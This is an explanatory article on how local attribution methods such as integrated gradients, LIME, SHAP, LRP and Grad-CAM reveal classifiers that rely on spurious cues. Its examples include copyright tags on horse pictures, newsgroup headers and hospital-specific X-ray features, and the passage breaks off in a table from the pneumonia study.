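# Using Local Explanations to Detect Classifiers That Rely on Irrelevant Content

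## When is a correct prediction made for the wrong reason?

About one in five horse photographs in PASCAL VOC 2007, a public image collection that researchers used to compare computer-vision systems, has a copyright tag in a corner. Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019), in *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, found that a system with excellent results on the collection correctly labelled these pictures "horse", but mainly because of the tag, which has nothing to do with horses.

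### How developers score a classifier

A classifier is a program that sorts inputs, such as photographs, recordings or passages of text, into a fixed set of categories. Developers usually train it on correctly labeled examples rather than write its rules by hand. The training procedure adjusts the program until its outputs match the labels. Given a new input, the trained classifier computes a score for every category and predicts the category with the highest score. Many classifiers scale their scores to add up to one, and people then read the top score as the classifier's confidence. For example, they take a score of 0.97 for "horse" to mean a 97% chance that the picture shows a horse.

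A flexible enough classifier could memorise its training examples, so developers test it on examples it hasn't seen. They split the data at random, train on one part and hold back the rest. Held-out accuracy is the share of the held-back inputs that the classifier labels correctly. A classifier that has only memorised its examples does badly on this measure. But a random split makes the two parts alike in nearly every other way. If a fifth of the horse pictures in one part carry a tag, about a fifth in the other do too, so a rule based on the tag works equally well in both.

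*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) gives a toy example in which a small neural network was trained to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training data, every star was at the top right or bottom left, every moon was at the top left or bottom right, and the moons were smaller than the stars. The network could therefore classify the pictures by shape, by the number of white pixels, or by position. All three rules also work on held-out pictures with the same layout, so testing on such pictures can't show which rule the network learned, however many are used. When the shapes were moved around, the network's accuracy fell to chance, because it had learned to go by position.

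Real data are rarely so uniform, but a few exceptions to the pattern do not help much in exposing a classifier that relies on it. Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, used synthetic pictures of a small red square on a plain background, where the task is to say whether the square is dark or bright. In one version of their data, 98% of the dark squares lie on a bright background and 98% of the bright squares on a dark one. A classifier that used only the background would score 98% on held-out pictures of this kind, but 50% on a test set with all four combinations of square and background brightness in equal numbers. Delzer and Bender held back 200 pictures for choosing between versions of a model, and only four of them broke the pattern. They made the data this lopsided to imitate fields such as medicine where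 examples are scarce.

### Why high confidence is no safeguard

A classifier that relies on the wrong cue can still give the correct category a high score. Training raises that score using any cue that works, and a tag that appears almost only on horse pictures is excellent evidence of "horse" within the collection.

A classifier is calibrated when its confidence matches its accuracy, so that 90% of the predictions it makes with 90% confidence are correct. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo et al., 2017) reported that neural networks were no longer well calibrated. Better calibration would not solve the problem of correct predictions made for the wrong reason, because developers usually measure calibration, like accuracy, on held-out data. If the red-square classifier that relies on the background reported 98% confidence on every picture, it would be perfectly calibrated until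 the backgrounds changed.

Confidence does not reliably drop when conditions change, either. In *Subtype Robustness Is Not Just Accuracy*, Su, Julbe i Juanola and Hu (2026) trained networks on 25 broad categories, such as "dog" and "fungus", and tested them on subtypes absent from the training data. The accuracy of one widely used network fell from 91% to 61%, while its average confidence fell only from 93% to 82%. When they instead degraded familiar pictures, for example with noise or blur, until accuracy had fallen by the same amount, confidence dropped much further. Su and colleagues did not plant or remove any cue, so their result bears on this question indirectly, but it shows that confidence can stay high when a picture looks normal and the classifier's rule no longer fits.

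A classifier can make a confident prediction from a very small part of an image. Carter, Jain and colleagues (2020), in *Overinterpretation reveals image classification model pathologies*, took networks trained on CIFAR-10, a benchmark of tiny pictures in ten categories, and blanked out pixels step by step, each time choosing those whose loss reduced confidence least. On average, fewer than 5% of the pixels were enough to keep confidence at 99%, and people could make no sense of what was left. New networks trained on the remaining pixels alone lost very little held-out accuracy. The benchmark itself therefore contains patterns that predict the label but mean nothing to a person, so the result is not just a quirk of how networks respond to mostly blank pictures.

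### Target concept, context and artefact

The target concept is what a label is supposed to stand for, such as the horse in a picture labelled "horse". Everything else in the input is non-target content. A cue is any part or property of the input that the classifier uses, whether it belongs to the target concept or to the non-target content.

Context is non-target content that accompanies the target in the world, such as water around boats, rails under trains, or grass under cows. A classifier that relies on context can miss a target that appears without it, or detect a target that is absent. Geirhos and colleagues describe networks that fail to recognise a cow on a beach, and a network that labelled a green hillside with no animals on it as a herd of grazing sheep.

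An artefact, by contrast, comes from the way people made or collected the data. Examples are the copyright tag on horse pictures and a marker that one hospital places on its X-rays. According to *Towards Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Samek and Müller, 2019), the makers of PASCAL VOC gathered their pictures automatically from Flickr, where horse pictures very often carried a copyright tag, and for years neither organisers nor competitors noticed. Such marks have nothing to do with horses or lungs, so their link to the label can vanish when the data come from somewhere else. The link between context and label is more likely to last. A classifier that recognises boats by the water around them will still be right most of the time, so its mistakes are rarer and harder to notice.

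One form of context is a separate, nameable object that co-occurs with the target. Samek and Müller cite a network that associated dumbbells with the arms lifting them and never learned "dumbbell" as an independent concept. Flowers play the same role in pictures of insects. Because such an object often touches or overlaps the target, someone who checks only roughly where the evidence lies can easily miss that the classifier relies on it.

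A correlation between a cue and a label is spurious when it holds in the data set but is not part of the task itself. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (Steinmann et al., 2024) traces such correlations to two origins, which match the division between context and artefact. Some already exist in the world. Waterbirds, for example, spend more time on water than landbirds do. Sampling creates others, as when a photographer's signature happens to appear only on the waterbird pictures. A classifier can use either kind, because it is trained on pictures and labels without being told what makes a bird a waterbird. If the background is easier to learn than the bird's shape, the classifier tends to rely on the background.

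### Irrelevant to which task?

Boats are nearly always on water, so water is good evidence of a boat. Someone trying to identify a blurred grey shape in the middle of a lake would be right to take the lake into account. The same habit leads to a mistake when the boat is on a trailer at the roadside. Water still predicts boats just as well in general, but it isn't part of what the word "boat" means.

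Whether a cue is irrelevant therefore depends on what someone wants the classifier to do. Steinmann and colleagues note that if the task were to sort their bird pictures by habitat, the background would be relevant, and a classifier that relied on the bird's beak and feet would be using a spurious correlation. Relevance also depends on the available categories. *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning* (Bell and Wang, 2024) discusses a photograph from ImageNet, a large benchmark with a thousand categories, that shows a person posing with a freshly caught fish. The photograph is labeled "tench", the name of the fish. The angler counts as non-target content only because ImageNet has no category for "angler" or "person".

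Statisticians use a stricter definition, under which a correlation is spurious if it is not causal. But a correlation can be useful without being causal. Bell and Wang give the example of tides and the brightness of the night. The phase of the moon affects both, and neither affects the other, but a model could predict the tide fairly well from the brightness. Of the 287 machine-learning papers they reviewed, only 12 relied on causality to explain what was wrong with a correlation. The largest group, 126 papers, objected that the correlation would not hold on new data, and 104 objected that it was not relevant to the task. Others objected that a person would not use it or that it did harm. A correlation can be open to one of these objections but not another. For example, the water around boats is not relevant to the task, but its correlation with boats mostly holds on new pictures, and whether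 that is good enough depends on the application.

A correct prediction is made for the wrong reason when the cues the classifier used are non-target content and their link to the label is not part of the task. Accuracy alone cannot identify such predictions, because we also have to decide what the task is and know which cues the classifier used.

### Clever Hans

The classic method for getting the second piece of information comes from the case of a horse named Hans. In the early 1900s, Wilhelm von Osten, a mathematics teacher, exhibited Hans, who appeared to add, read and tell the date, and who answered by tapping a hoof. A commission that included a veterinarian and a circus manager investigated in 1904 and found no trickery. Observers suspected the questioner's hat, a hand moving in a pocket full of carrots, whispering, and rays from the human brain.

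In *Clever Hans*, the psychologist Oskar Pfungst, who published his investigation in 1907, describes testing whether the horse relied on the questioner. An experimenter first held up number cards that Hans could see but no person present could. Hans answered 8% of these trials correctly, compared with 98% when the questioner knew the number, so he was evidently getting the answer from the questioner. To find out how, Pfungst fitted him with large blinders. Hans answered correctly in 89% of the 56 trials in which he could see the questioner, and in 2 of the 35 in which he could not.

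The trials with blinders on and the questioner in view matter as much as the failures, because they rule out the possibility that the blinders merely upset the horse. Pfungst also mixed the two kinds of trial together to rule out tiredness. In an earlier attempt with smaller blinders, he could not be sure in more than a third of the trials whether Hans had peered round the edge, and the horse got most of these doubtful trials right. Counting them as trials without sight would have wrongly suggested that Hans could answer without seeing the questioner.

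Pfungst then identified the signal by watching von Osten. Without knowing it, questioners leaned forward slightly after asking, which started the tapping, and jerked their heads up slightly when the right number came, which stopped it. Pfungst confirmed this by giving the signals deliberately. He asked Hans for the sum of three and four and stayed bent forward until the count reached 14, and Hans tapped 14.

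Researchers who study learning programs have borrowed the name and the method. Sturm (2016), in *The "Horse" Inside*, used "horse" for a music-analysis system that appears to solve a problem but does not, and Lapuschkin and colleagues applied the full name, Clever Hans, to image classifiers. A Clever Hans predictor is a model that scores well by using a spurious correlation. An intervention test applies Pfungst's procedure to such a model. The tester removes the suspected cue from an input, or inserts it where it does not belong, and measures how the prediction changes. Pfungst's precautions also apply. Painting over a tag damages the picture as well, so a careful tester paints over a patch of the same size elsewhere and compares the results.

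### Local and global explanations

An intervention test requires a guess about which cue to remove. Pfungst had a hint from the horse's behaviour, since Hans never seemed to look at the objects he was supposed to count and strained to keep the questioner in sight. A classifier shows no such behaviour, and a photograph contains many things one might try to remove.

Explanation methods can narrow the search. A local explanation accounts for a single prediction, often through an attribution, which gives each part of the input a number for its share in the result. For pictures, researchers usually display these numbers as a heatmap, a coloured overlay on the image. A global explanation describes the model as a whole, for instance by constructing an input that the model would score as a perfect example of a category.

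Local and averaged explanations can differ because a classifier may use different cues for different inputs. Lapuschkin and colleagues found that a network relied on the wheelhouse in one picture of a ship and on the sails or the bow in another. An average over all the ship pictures shows only that the important region lies near the centre. Averaging can also hide a cue that matters in a fifth of the horse pictures, while a local explanation of a single tagged picture may reveal it. But that explanation covers only one prediction and doesn't show how often the same thing happens elsewhere.

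### Shallow and deep models

Classifiers also differ in where their cues come from. For a shallow feature-based model, people design a fixed procedure that computes a list of measurements, called features, from each input. These may be word counts for a text, or Fisher vectors for a picture, which summarise the statistics of many small patches. A simple classifier then learns how much weight to give each feature. A deep model is a neural network with many layers that learns its own features from raw pixels or words.

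Bell and Wang point out that writing a recipe required developers to state what they thought relevant, and that learned features removed this step. Shallow models can still rely on irrelevant content, however. The classifier that relied on the copyright tag was a shallow one, built on Fisher vectors. Its recipe specified how to measure patches of a picture but had no way to leave out patches with writing on them. The design of a network can sometimes prevent it from using a particular cue. Geirhos and colleagues note that a convolutional network applies the same detectors at every position in a picture, so it could not have used position to tell their stars from their moons. It could still have used the count of white pixels.

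## How do explanation methods assign a prediction to parts of the input?

Attribution methods differ mainly in what they compare a prediction with. A classifier small enough to work out by hand makes the differences visible. Suppose it decides whether a photograph shows a horse from three measurements: whether there is a copyright tag (0 or 1), how horse-like the outlines are (0 to 1), and how much of the ground is grass (0 to 1). It computes

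score = 2.0 × tag + 0.8 × shape + 0.3 × grass − 1.0

and predicts "horse" if the score is above zero. The constant −1.0, the bias, is the score of a picture with none of the three. For a tagged photograph of a half-hidden horse on grass, with tag = 1, shape = 0.5 and grass = 1, the score is 2.0 + 0.4 + 0.3 − 1.0 = 1.7. The logistic function, 1/(1 + e^(−score)), turns this into a confidence of 0.85. Without the tag the score is −0.3, the confidence is 0.43, and the prediction changes to "not a horse". An explanation of this prediction ought to give most of the credit to the tag.

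### Gradients and integrated gradients

The gradient gives the rate at which the score changes when each measurement changes slightly. Here it is 2.0 for the tag, 0.8 for the shape and 0.3 for the grass. These rates measure how sensitive the score is to each measurement, not how much each measurement contributed to it. In a picture with no tag, the gradient for the tag is still 2.0, although the tag adds nothing to the score. For the picture with the tag, multiplying each rate by the measured value gives 2.0, 0.4 and 0.3, which add up to the score when the bias is included. For a model that only weights and adds its inputs, these products and the bias fully account for the prediction.

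Deep models are more complicated, and a gradient describes only how the output changes close to the input. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) gives the example of a function that rises from 0 to 1 as its input goes from 0 to 1, then stays flat. At an input of 2 the gradient is zero, so the only input gets an attribution of zero even though it raised the output from 0 to 1. The toy classifier has a milder form of this problem. At a confidence of 0.85 the logistic curve has started to flatten, and gradient times input gives attributions of 0.26, 0.05 and 0.04. These sum to 0.35, but the confidence is 0.58 higher than the 0.27 for an empty picture.

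Sundararajan and colleagues' remedy, integrated gradients, follows the prediction all the way from a baseline, an input that stands for the absence of information. For pictures they suggest a black image. The method blends the baseline into the real input in small steps, averages the gradients along the way, and multiplies the average by the total change in each part:

attribution of part i = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

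Here F is the model's output, x the input, x′ the baseline, and α runs from 0 to 1. In the toy case, the average slope of the logistic curve between the empty picture and the real one is 0.214, compared with 0.131 at the real picture. The tag gets 2.0 × 0.214 = 0.43, the shape 0.09 and the grass 0.06. The total is 0.58, which is the difference between the output for the input and the output for the baseline. Integrated gradients always add up to this difference, a property called completeness, so developers can use the total to check whether they have used enough steps. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 steps were usually enough to come within 5%, though a translation model needed up to 1,000.

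The attribution depends on the baseline. If the baseline is an empty meadow, with grass = 1, the grass gets exactly zero because it's the same in both pictures. That zero is correct for this comparison, but it can't reveal that the classifier uses grass. With a black baseline, the factor (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) is zero for every black pixel, so a tag printed in pure black would get no attribution of its own.

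The original case for integrated gradients rested partly on proofs that it is the only method with certain desirable properties. Others later found counterexamples to those claims. In *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method*, Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023) cite these counterexamples and prove four replacement claims, each of which shows that the method is unique only within a defined class of attribution methods.

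### Occlusion

A more direct approach, called occlusion, is to cover part of the picture, run the classifier again and record how far the score falls. *Grad-CAM* (Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues, 2016) traces it to Zeiler and Fergus. Setting the toy example's three measurements to zero one at a time lowers the score by 2.0, 0.4 and 0.3, and the confidence by 0.42, 0.06 and 0.04.

Occlusion only requires running the classifier, so it works on any classifier, even without access to its inner workings. It needs one run per patch and one for the intact picture, so a photograph cut into a 14-by-14 grid takes 197 runs. The covering acts as the baseline, and part of the drop in score may come from the covering itself rather than from the loss of what it hides.

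Covering one part at a time also gives odd results when parts work together. Suppose a picture has two copyright tags and either is enough for a score of 1. Covering just one doesn't change the score, so both get zero. If the score is instead tag × shape, with both equal to 1, covering either one reduces the score to 0. Each then gets 1, for a total of 2, although the score was only 1. A method can avoid both results only by covering parts in combination.

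### LIME

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, assign a prediction to parts of the input with LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations). LIME approximates the classifier near one input with a model simple enough for a person to understand.

The first step is to divide the input into parts that a person can recognise. For a text these are its words, and for a picture they are superpixels, which are patches of similar neighbouring pixels. Each part is either on or off. LIME then generates thousands of altered copies with randomly chosen parts off, deleting the words or greying out the superpixels, and runs the classifier on every copy. Copies close to the original count for more. Their weight is π = exp(−D²/σ²), where D is the distance from the original and σ sets the width of the neighbourhood. Finally, LIME fits a linear model g to the classifier's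 outputs f by minimising the weighted squared loss,

Σ π(z) × (f(z) − g(z))²

where the sum runs over the altered copies z. The coefficients of g are the explanation. To keep it readable, LIME allows at most K parts to have a coefficient other than zero.

With three parts, there are only eight possible copies. The toy classifier's confidence is 0.85 with everything on, 0.43 with only the tag off, 0.73 with only the tag on and 0.27 with everything off. *An Analysis of LIME for Text Data* (Mardaoui and Garreau, 2021) gives the weights that the software uses by default for text. For three parts, they are 1 for the original, 0.76 for a copy with one part off, 0.24 with two off and nearly zero with all three off. Fitting the eight copies with these weights gives coefficients of 0.43 for the tag, 0.07 for the shape and 0.05 for the grass. Equal weights would give 0.45, 0.08 and 0.06. With K = 1,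 the explanation would list only the tag, so a reader wouldn't learn that the grass played a part.

The choice of neighbourhood matters more in less orderly models. Mardaoui and Garreau know of no principled way to set the neighbourhood's width, and in one of their examples the coefficient of the word "came" changed from negative to positive as the width grew. But their analysis supports LIME on simple models. For a linear text classifier, LIME's coefficient for each word is roughly proportional to the classifier's weight for that word times the word's value in the document.

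Running the classifier takes most of the time needed to explain a prediction. In 2016, Ribeiro and colleagues needed under three seconds on a laptop to explain a prediction from a model made of 1,000 decision trees, using 5,000 altered copies of the input, but about ten minutes per picture for a large image network.

### Shapley values

LIME's weights are a matter of judgement. Shapley values replace them with a rule from game theory that Lloyd Shapley published in 1953 for dividing a group's earnings among its members. The idea is to add the parts one by one in every possible order, note how much each changes the prediction when it arrives, and average. If v(S) is the prediction when only the parts in the set S are present, and d is the number of parts, the value of part i is

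φᵢ = Σ [|S|! (d − |S| − 1)! / d!] × [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)]

where the sum runs over all sets S that leave out i. The second bracket is the change that i makes on joining S, and the first is the share of orderings in which exactly the members of S come before i.

Averaging over the orders in which parts can be added handles both of the cases that are awkward for occlusion. When either of two tags is enough, whichever comes first adds 1 and the other adds nothing, so each averages 0.5. When the score is tag × shape, whichever comes second adds 1, so each again averages 0.5. In the toy classifier, the tag adds 0.46 to the confidence if it comes first and 0.42 if it comes last, and its average over the six orders is 0.44.

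On the raw score, gradient times input and all the later methods give 2.0, 0.4 and 0.3 when zero stands for absence, because the toy score is a plain sum. On the confidence they differ slightly:

| Method | Tag | Shape | Grass | Sum before rounding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient × input | 0.26 | 0.05 | 0.04 | 0.35 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.43 | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.58 |
| Occlusion | 0.42 | 0.06 | 0.04 | 0.52 |
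| LIME, default text weights | 0.43 | 0.07 | 0.05 | 0.56 |
| Shapley values | 0.44 | 0.08 | 0.06 | 0.58 |

*A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) grouped Shapley values, LIME, LRP and other methods under the name SHAP, showing that they all explain a prediction as a sum of one number per part of the input. It also showed that only Shapley values have three properties together: the numbers add up to the prediction, a missing part gets zero, and a part's number never falls when the model changes so that the part contributes at least as much in every combination with other parts.

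The theorem does not define what it means for a part to be missing. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, describe this as often the most consequential choice in a Shapley explanation. SHAP usually compares the input with the average of the data. For a linear model with independent inputs, the value of a part is its weight times its difference from the average. If the averages in the toy example are 0.1 for the tag, 0.3 for the shape and 0.5 for the grass, the tag gets 2.0 × (1 − 0.1) = 1.8, the shape 0.16 and the grass 0.15, on top of an average score of −0.41. In a picture without a tag, the tag gets −0.2, so its absence counts as evidence against a horse, whereas with a baseline of zero it would get 0.

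How a method fills in missing parts of the input matters most when a cue and the target concept occur together, as they do in any spurious correlation. Suppose a classifier scores every tagged picture 2 and all others 0, and half the pictures in the data have both a horse and a tag while the rest have neither. If the method fills in a missing tag at random, regardless of what else is in the picture, the horse shape doesn't change the expected score, so the tag gets 1 and the shape gets 0. If the method instead averages over pictures that match the known parts, a horse shape implies a tag and raises the expected score from 1 to 2. The tag and the shape then get 0.5 each, even though the shape has no effect on the classifier. Lundberg and Lee define SHAP values by this second method, but their practical approximations usually treat the parts as independent, as the first method does. Independence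 is the better assumption for finding irrelevant cues, although it requires running the classifier on combinations that never occur in the data.

Computing exact Shapley values for an input with d parts requires a prediction for every combination of parts, which is 2^d predictions, or more than a million for 20 parts. Kernel SHAP, Lundberg and Lee's approximation for arbitrary models, samples combinations and fits a linear model as LIME does, but with weights that reproduce Shapley values. The weights are largest for combinations that include almost all or almost none of the parts. With ten parts, a combination containing one part gets 70 times the weight of a combination containing five.

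### Layer-wise relevance propagation

Occlusion, LIME and Kernel SHAP use only the classifier's inputs and outputs. *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation* (Bach, Binder and colleagues, 2015) introduced layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which uses the classifier's internal structure. Each neuron in a network multiplies its inputs by weights, adds the products and a bias, and passes the sum through a simple function, commonly ReLU, which replaces negative sums with zero. LRP divides the output score among the neurons that produced it, then divides each neuron's share among that neuron's inputs, and so on back to the pixels. The amount that reaches a pixel is its relevance.

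The conservation rule requires the relevance in every layer to add up to the same total, the score. Many ways of dividing satisfy this, so LRP is a family of rules. The basic rule divides in proportion to contribution:

Rᵢ = Σⱼ (zᵢⱼ / zⱼ) × Rⱼ

Here zᵢⱼ is the output of neuron i times the weight of its connection to neuron j, and zⱼ is the sum of these products over all of neuron j's inputs, plus its bias. The toy classifier amounts to a single neuron, so the rule assigns 2.0, 0.4 and 0.3 to the inputs and the remaining −1.0 to the bias.

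A network with one more layer shows how the rules differ. Let it have two hidden neurons and no biases:

A = ReLU(2 × tag − 1 × grass) = 1.0

B = ReLU(1 × shape + 0.2 × grass) = 0.7

score = A + B = 1.7

It gives the same photograph the same score as the toy classifier does. The basic rule first assigns 1.0 to A and 0.7 to B. It then divides A's 1.0 into 2/1 × 1.0 = 2.0 for the tag and −1.0 for the grass, and B's 0.7 into 0.5 for the shape and 0.2 for the grass. The totals are 2.0 for the tag, 0.5 for the shape and −0.8 for the grass, which add up to 1.7.

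If a neuron's positive and negative inputs nearly cancel, zⱼ is close to zero and the basic rule gives enormous values. The ε rule prevents this by adding a small number ε to the denominator, with the same sign as zⱼ. Some relevance disappears in the process. The αβ rule instead divides positive and negative contributions separately:

Rᵢ = Σⱼ (α × zᵢⱼ⁺/zⱼ⁺ − β × zᵢⱼ⁻/zⱼ⁻) × Rⱼ, with α − β = 1

The plus and minus signs mark the positive and negative parts. Bach, Montavon and colleagues (2015), in *Analyzing Classifiers*, use α = 2 and β = 1 for a deep network, and also extend LRP to Fisher vectors. (The original LRP paper puts a plus sign before β, so there α and β add up to one.) With α = 1 and β = 0, the rule ignores negative contributions altogether. These are the results for the two-layer network, along with what happens when each measurement is set to zero:

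| | Tag | Shape | Grass | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LRP, basic rule | 2.0 | 0.5 | −0.8 | 1.7 |
| LRP, ε rule with ε = 1 | 0.63 | 0.13 | −0.26 | 0.50 |
| LRP, αβ rule with α = 1, β = 0 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 1.7 |
| Shapley values, baseline of zero | 1.5 | 0.5 | −0.3 | 1.7 |
| Fall in score when the part is removed | 1.0 | 0.5 | −0.8 | 0.7 |

Every row gives the tag the most credit, but the rows differ on the grass. Removing the grass raises the score to 2.5, which is consistent with the basic rule, whereas the αβ rule counts grass as evidence for a horse. For the tag, the αβ rule matches the effect of removal. Without the tag, neuron A would receive −1, which ReLU turns into 0, so the score falls by 1.0 rather than 2.0. Both sets of relevances satisfy the conservation rule exactly, so conservation alone can't determine which better describes what the network would do.

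LRP needs no baseline picture, but Lundberg and Lee point out that it has an implicit one, in which every neuron in the network has an output of zero. LRP takes little compute, only one forward and one backward pass, but it requires access to the network's weights. Sundararajan and colleagues object that LRP can give different attributions for two networks whose outputs are identical for every input, because the attributions depend on how each network computes its output. Integrated gradients and methods that only run the model don't have this problem.

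### Grad-CAM

Convolutional networks, the standard design for image recognition for much of the 2010s, compute grids called feature maps, each of which records where a certain pattern occurs in the picture. Grad-CAM uses the last set of these maps. Selvaraju and colleagues take the gradient of a category's score with respect to each map and average it over all positions to get the map's weight. They then multiply each map by its weight, add up the results, and set negative totals to zero. If tag, shape and grass were three such maps, each active in a single cell, and the toy score summed their cells, the weights would be 2.0, 0.8 and 0.3. The heatmap would then show 2.0 at the tag, 0.4 at the horse and 0.3 at the grass. Grad-CAM needs one forward run and part of a backward pass to show which regions support a category. In Selvaraju and colleagues' examples, its maps resembled those from occlusion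 and took far less computation. But the grid was only 14 by 14 cells in the networks they describe, so a small tag near a hoof can merge with the horse. The heatmap also never shows evidence against the category, because negative totals are set to zero.

### Methods in use on transformers

Transformers, the networks behind today's language models, process a text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Each token draws on the others through attention, a set of weights that the network computes for each text. Older attribution methods can be applied to transformers with some changes. *Matryoshka attribution* (2026) notes that researchers who study the inner workings of language models rediscovered gradient times input under the name attribution patching. RelP, a recent form of LRP, changes how gradients pass through certain operations and then computes gradient times input. It treats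 the attention weights as fixed numbers, whereas AttnLRP, another form of LRP, also sends relevance back through the calculation of those weights.

LRP seems to work better than plain gradients. *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild* (2026) uses AttnLRP to analyse mistakes by language models. In one of its tests, input changes guided by either of two LRP variants repaired all 60 failures, while changes guided by plain gradients left some unrepaired. Integrated gradients are still used through toolkits such as Captum. SHAP is also still used, although *Applied Explainability for Large Language Models* (2026) warns that it requires a lot of computation on long texts.

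The choice of method often depends on access to the model's internals. Companies that offer a model only through an online interface do not expose its gradients or attention weights. *Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates* (2026) points out that this leaves methods that alter the input and observe the output, which are costly for models that generate text.

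### Reading an attribution for non-target content

An attribution from LIME or LRP explains the classifier's output for only one category, so the same photograph has one heatmap for "horse" and another for "car". A tag in the photograph can show up as strong evidence in the first heatmap and not appear in the second. Someone investigating a wrong prediction may need both heatmaps.

An attribution also depends on whether it explains a category's score or the classifier's confidence in that category. Confidences add up to one across categories, so anything that lowers the "car" score raises the confidence in "horse". If grass adds 0.3 to the horse score and takes 1.0 off the car score, it raises the horse score relative to the car score by 1.3. Grass would then look minor in an attribution of the horse score but could be the main factor in an attribution of the confidence. LRP normally starts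 from the score, before it is converted to a confidence.

A positive value means that a part counted in favour of the category, and a negative value means that it counted against it. Heatmaps often show positive values in red and negative values in blue. In a heatmap for "horse", negative values on a car can mean that the classifier treats the car as evidence against a horse. A value near zero is harder to interpret because it may mean either that the classifier ignored the part or that two effects cancelled. The effects would cancel for the grass in the two-layer network, for example, if its weight in neuron B were 1 instead of 0.2.

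A heatmap's colours can mislead about how much each part contributes. Software often divides each heatmap by its own largest value, so the strongest part always appears in full colour. In the toy picture without its tag, the shape contributes 0.4 and the grass 0.3. The shape would appear in deep red even though the score is −0.3 and the prediction is "not a horse". Bach and colleagues, who introduced LRP, recommend scaling a whole set of pictures by a common maximum when the purpose is to see how the classifier decides. The colours also show relevance per pixel, so a large, faint region can contribute as much as a small, bright one. A tag of 400 pixels with a relevance of 0.005 each has a total of 2.0, and so does a meadow of 20,000 pixels with 0.0001 each, but the meadow is 50 times fainter. Adding up the relevance over the target and over everything else is safer than looking for the brightest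 spot.

Even a correct heatmap shows where the evidence is but not which of its properties the classifier uses. If a heatmap highlights a horse's flank, the classifier could be using its outline, its colour or the texture of its coat. Some cues have no particular location. Ribeiro and colleagues mention a model that labels sepia-toned pictures "retro". No selection of superpixels could explain that label, because every part of the picture is sepia.

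Sundararajan and colleagues applied integrated gradients to a network that predicts the type of answer a question needs. In "did charles oakley play more minutes than robert parish?", the method highlighted "charles" as evidence for a yes/no answer, which they considered an undesirable correlation. Their reading is plausible, but the attribution compares the question with one particular baseline, in which zeros replace the words. To find out whether the name itself matters, one would replace it with another name and see whether the score changes, then put "charles" into other kinds of questions.

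A single heatmap is a hypothesis about which cue the classifier used, and editing the image can test it. When Lapuschkin and colleagues cut the copyright tag out of horse pictures, the Fisher vector classifier's score for "horse" fell sharply, and when they pasted the tag onto a photograph of a Ferrari, the prediction changed from "car" to "horse".

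## What have explanations found in text, medical and speech classifiers?

Cutting the tag out of the horse pictures gave direct evidence that the classifier was using it. The evidence for text, X-ray and speech classifiers is more mixed. In some cases an attribution highlighted the cue and a test confirmed that the classifier relied on it, while in others researchers showed this without using any explanation method.

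### Newsgroup headers

In 2016, Ribeiro and colleagues trained a shallow classifier, a support vector machine, to tell posts about Christianity from posts about atheism using only the words in each post. The posts came from 20 Newsgroups, a standard collection of messages from online discussion groups. The classifier labelled 94% of held-out posts correctly. But LIME's explanation of one prediction included the words "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which come from message headers and have no connection with either subject. "Posting" occurred in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were in the atheism class.

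If the classes are the same size, a rule that checks only for the header word "Posting", answering "atheism" when it appears and "Christianity" otherwise, is right 72% of the time. That is about halfway between guessing, at 50%, and the classifier's accuracy of 94%. Removing the headers didn't solve the problem, because the classifier then used the names of people who posted often.

Ribeiro and colleagues collected 819 web pages on each subject to test the classifier outside the newsgroups. Its accuracy on them was 57.3%, where guessing would give 50%. They also trained a second version after removing many of the suspect words by hand. Its accuracy was lower on the newsgroups, at 88.6%, but higher on the web pages, at 69.0%, so anyone choosing between the two by held-out accuracy would have picked the version that did worse on the web pages.

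The comparison is good evidence that words of this kind were doing damage, though it does not isolate "Posting" from the rest. Web pages also differ from newsgroup posts in length, style and vocabulary, which may be why even the cleaned classifier lost almost 20 points on them. For "Posting" itself the evidence comes from LIME, whose word deletions already amount to a rough intervention test. (The same paper's classifier that told wolves from huskies by the snow is not a discovery of this kind, since Ribeiro and colleagues trained it to be bad for an experiment with people.)

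### Pneumonia and the hospital

Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, used 158,323 chest X-rays from three American hospital systems. They trained a convolutional network on X-rays from two, Mount Sinai Hospital and the National Institutes of Health (NIH), and kept the third, in Indiana, for testing. They measured performance by AUC, the chance that the network scores a randomly chosen X-ray with pneumonia higher than a randomly chosen one without it. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. The network reached 0.931 on new X-rays from the first two hospitals and 0.815 on those from Indiana.

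The network's AUC of 0.931 on the combined pictures is odd, because it reached only 0.805 on the Mount Sinai pictures alone and 0.733 on the NIH pictures alone. The difference arises because 34.2% of the Mount Sinai pictures showed pneumonia, compared with 1.2% of the NIH pictures. As a result, 91% of the pneumonia pictures came from Mount Sinai and 80% of the others came from the NIH. A rule that ranks every Mount Sinai picture above every NIH picture has an AUC of 0.861 without using any information about the lungs.

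Zech and colleagues then tested whether unequal pneumonia rates lead a network to use the hospital as a cue. They assembled five sets of 20,000 patients, with half of each set from each hospital. They kept the overall pneumonia rate at 5% and varied only how the cases were divided between the hospitals.

| Pneumonia rate at Mount Sinai | Pneumonia rate at the NIH | AUC at these two hospitals | AUC in Indiana |
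|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 9% | 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 1% | 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

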